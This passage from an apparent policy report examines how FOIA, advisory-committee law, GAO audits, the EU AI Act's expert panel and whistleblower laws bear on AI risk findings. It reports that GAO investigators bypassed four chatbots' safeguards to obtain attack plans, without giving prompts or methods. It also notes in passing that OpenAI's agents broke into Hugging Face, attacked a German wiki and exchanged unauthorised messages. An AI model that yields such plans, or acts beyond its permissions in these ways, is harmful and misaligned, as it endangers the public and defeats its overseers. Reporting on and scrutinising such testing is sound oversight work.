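The unpublished NIST report on the Arlington tests is a better candidate, since nobody has suggested that it is classified. NIST is plainly an agency, and much of what the testers found is factual. For example, The Decoder reports that Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The exemption for business secrets fits such a finding poorly, because the testers discovered it themselves. NIST could more plausibly withhold the criticism of its risk categories as internal advice, but since 2016 agencies have also had to show that disclosure would foreseeably cause harm.

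A requester would be less likely to get the emails in which officials discussed whether to publish, because the third exemption is meant to protect such deliberations. The Act is therefore more likely to reveal what the testers found than why NIST kept it from the public.

Officials can also prepare for a request. Bazelon suggested that the exemption might cover even a factual report if it answered an official's specific questions, because the answers would reveal what the official was considering. A department that wants to keep an assessment private could therefore commission it by sending a list of specific questions.

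The case for keeping advice private is serious. Bazelon's colleague Malcolm Wilkey agreed with the result, but wrote that officials need frank advice and will not get it if their advisers fear disclosure. He thought the public should hold the president responsible for the decision, whatever his staff had recommended. That argument is strongest for a junior official's first thoughts and weaker for an outside panel's measurements, which are the same whether or not other people read them. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freedom of Information Act exemptions tightly construed* (1971) adds that the exemption guards against premature disclosure, and that this concern hardly applied to the airliner because the president had already made his position public.

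### What the Advisory Committee Act can reach

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless all the members work for the government. The sponsor must balance the members' points of view and guard against undue influence, including its own. The committee must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and let people see its papers unless a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. The Act is also one of the few laws that require a sponsor to respond to its advisers. When a presidential committee issues a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what he will do about it or why he will do nothing.

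Two gaps let officials avoid most of these requirements. First, hiring a company to write a study, as the State Department did with Gladstone, does not create a committee, and courts have also exempted panels that a contractor assembles. Second, a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee can meet in private. The parent must then discuss the subcommittee's work in public, but it may approve a finished text in a few minutes.

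The Act probably did not apply to the Arlington exercise, because the testers were trying to break products rather than agree on advice. It does apply to PCAST, the presidential council reviewing AI risk, because most of its members work outside the government. PCAST would have to debate its final report in public, except for any classified material, and Trump would have to reply to Congress once the report was public. A small group could still draft the report in private. Several technology executives sit on the council, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the Act's requirement that membership be balanced.

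The White House can avoid even these duties by taking advice through the Super Intelligence Force, whose members are mostly officials. Two outsiders take part, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2005 that an outsider counts as a member only if he has a vote or a veto. Under that ruling, the task force can hear from both without opening its meetings.

Public meetings can also discourage candor. An executive is unlikely to describe a weakness in his company's safeguards while competitors and reporters listen, and a scientist may be less willing to admit a doubt. Running a committee takes staff, public notices and months of preparation, so an official in a hurry has good reason to hire a contractor or telephone an expert instead. When that happens, the formal advice that the Act opens to the public has less influence on decisions.

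### An auditor that tested chatbots in secret

No department can veto a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president appoints its head for a 15-year term, with the Senate's consent, from candidates that a congressional commission recommends. Members of both parties have asked GAO about AI and terrorism. In March, Pfluger (2026), who chairs a Republican-led House subcommittee, asked how extremists' use of AI had changed law enforcement's work and how agencies cooperate with technology companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked how criminals could misuse commercial AI tools, and GAO ran an experiment to answer her.

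GAO has tested agencies covertly for many years. Its *Investigative Operations* describes investigators who used counterfeit documents to bring radioactive material across the US border. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the four developers' knowledge. According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators chose these products using surveys and web traffic data. They randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario in which an attacker wanted mass casualties, and the other two to one in which the attacker wanted to cause economic damage through the electrical grid.

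All four products refused some requests, withdrew information or suspended an account. The investigators got past the safeguards every time, and each attempt took less than 12 hours to produce enough information to assemble a plan. They checked the plans through research, site visits and consultations with experts, and judged them largely viable. However, WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an AP story, mentions that roads were misplaced on a map and that one plan overlooked high walls.

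GAO ran only four tests, one for each product, so it could not compare the products or estimate how often an attacker would succeed. Even if the tests were equivalent, a true success rate of only half would produce four successes one time in 16. The lack of a control group is a more important limit. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what a person could find without AI, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

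The companies also questioned how much of each plan came from the chatbot. OpenAI complained that GAO had not clearly separated ChatGPT's answers from what the investigators added, and the investigators had in fact drawn on outside sources and their own experience. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and accepted that three fell short of its policies. OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the requests that had led to those three, but nobody outside the company has verified this. Google also said it had since improved its models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. That explains a lighter check, but it also means a domestic attacker could get the same treatment by buying a subscription.

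The companies' figures do not refute the main result, because an attacker can be refused many times and still eventually get what he needs. In a GAO video that FedScoop describes, Kevin Walsh, the director responsible, said that one company had classified more than 300 of the exchanges, in roughly equal shares, as harmless answers, refusals or attempts to steer the user towards something safer.

GAO withheld the prompts, the methods of bypassing the safeguards and the names attached to each result. Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the research at all (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). The published version shows that a government body can release the conclusions of such research without the dangerous details. But the cuts made it harder for the companies to repair the faults. Scripps News'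 *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results.

The 61-page report is dated 16 October but came out on 18 November, two weeks after the midterm elections. GAO lets the member who requested a report hold it back for up to 30 days, which may explain most of the delay. So even when an auditor is independent of the departments, its publication dates can depend on a legislator. By November, the companies had replaced the versions GAO had tested in the spring.

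GAO bought access like any other customer, so it needed no one's permission but could not examine an unreleased model. It can demand records from federal agencies but has no general power to inspect a private laboratory. It made no recommendations because its recommendations go to agencies, and these were private products. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that Hassan wants legislation. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans an early hearing. GAO had already concluded in an earlier paper that developers' incentives favour performance over preventing misuse, which is an argument for letting auditors test more than the finished product.

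### The European panel that can issue an alert

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order them to correct faults and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A scientific panel advises the Commission. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June, and the list in Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* includes Yoshua Bengio.

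Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which carries extra duties for developers. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities for that category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The panel must state the facts and its reasons, and a majority, at least 31 of the 60 members, must approve the alert.

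The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members of the panel start preparing an alert whenever they like, so officials cannot keep that work from starting by not requesting it.

The Act requires little of the Commission after an alert. The Commission may use its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting changes, but it must first inform a board of national representatives. It does not have to follow the panel's advice, and an alert might lead to nothing.

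The Commission also has considerable control over the panel's work. It chooses the members, appoints a chair from among them after hearing the panel's recommendation, and helps run the secretariat. It can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. If the panel wants information from a developer, the member in charge of the task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse. To gather evidence more openly, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise a hearing if three members request one, and the secretariat must publish the conclusions.

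Publication is also uncertain. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last phrase could cover many things, including a trade dispute. Members may not release confidential material themselves.

No alert was publicly known by late November 2026, though the Commission might not announce one. The panel had been in office for six weeks when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A European association of small technology firms called Europe's response to the break-in "silence". The Act's duties mostly concern models on the European market, so the panel may have doubted its authority over the main model, a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The Commission also has political reasons for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine for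 Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

There are good arguments for these limits. The majority vote protects developers from a handful of alarmed scientists, since an alert could badly damage a company's business even if it proved mistaken. Confidentiality encourages companies to share more information. But a danger could spread within days, before 31 people agree to issue an alert, and a confidential alert puts no public pressure on the Commission to act.

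### A bill to give CAISI a legal basis

CAISI has less legal protection than any of these bodies because the Commerce Department set it up and no law requires it to exist. On 25 June 2026, about two weeks after news of the halt to its public reports, the House science committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, considered the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal after conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts it could hire.

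Such a law would mainly protect the commissioning stage, because a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre alone. But Congress would still have to fund the centre each year, and the Pentagon's test office lost more than half its staff even though a statute protected its existence. According to Roll Call, the committee debated CAISI's money and staff, not who could block a report. A duty to report directly to Congress, like the one the Pentagon's test office has, would better protect the centre's findings.

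Developers lend CAISI their models voluntarily and might stop if that duty sent every finding to politicians. A detailed statute could also confine the centre's work to the dangers legislators worried about in 2026. The bill may not advance on its own, because Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader package that would combine it with rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

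### Protection for laboratory staff

None of the American laws above lets an outsider see what happens inside a private laboratory before a model's release. Employees can see it, and California and the EU protect some of those who report it:

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Whistleblower directive of 2019, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
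| Who has protection | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with power to act | The company, national authorities or the AI Office |
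| Telling the press | No protection under this Act | Protection in some cases, for example if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent |

California also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who used it. The EU's AI Office has introduced an online tool for confidential reports, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

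These laws help when a company decides what a government may know, but they would not have covered every recent warning. The California Act does not protect leaks to the press, so the OpenAI employees who spoke to reporters about the attack on a German wiki could not rely on it. It may also not protect someone who trains models but has no responsibility for safety, though an older state law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities. EU law protects more people and more kinds of disclosure, but most staff of the leading laboratories work in California. Although a European regulator could investigate what they reported, a European court would struggle to reverse a dismissal in San Francisco.

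Companies argue that employees may leak trade secrets or misread a test they saw only part of. California addresses these concerns with a high threshold. Its law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The threshold discourages weak complaints but also excludes many early signs of trouble. For example, a researcher who noticed the first unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents in May 2026 would have struggled to argue that the messages put 50 lives at risk.
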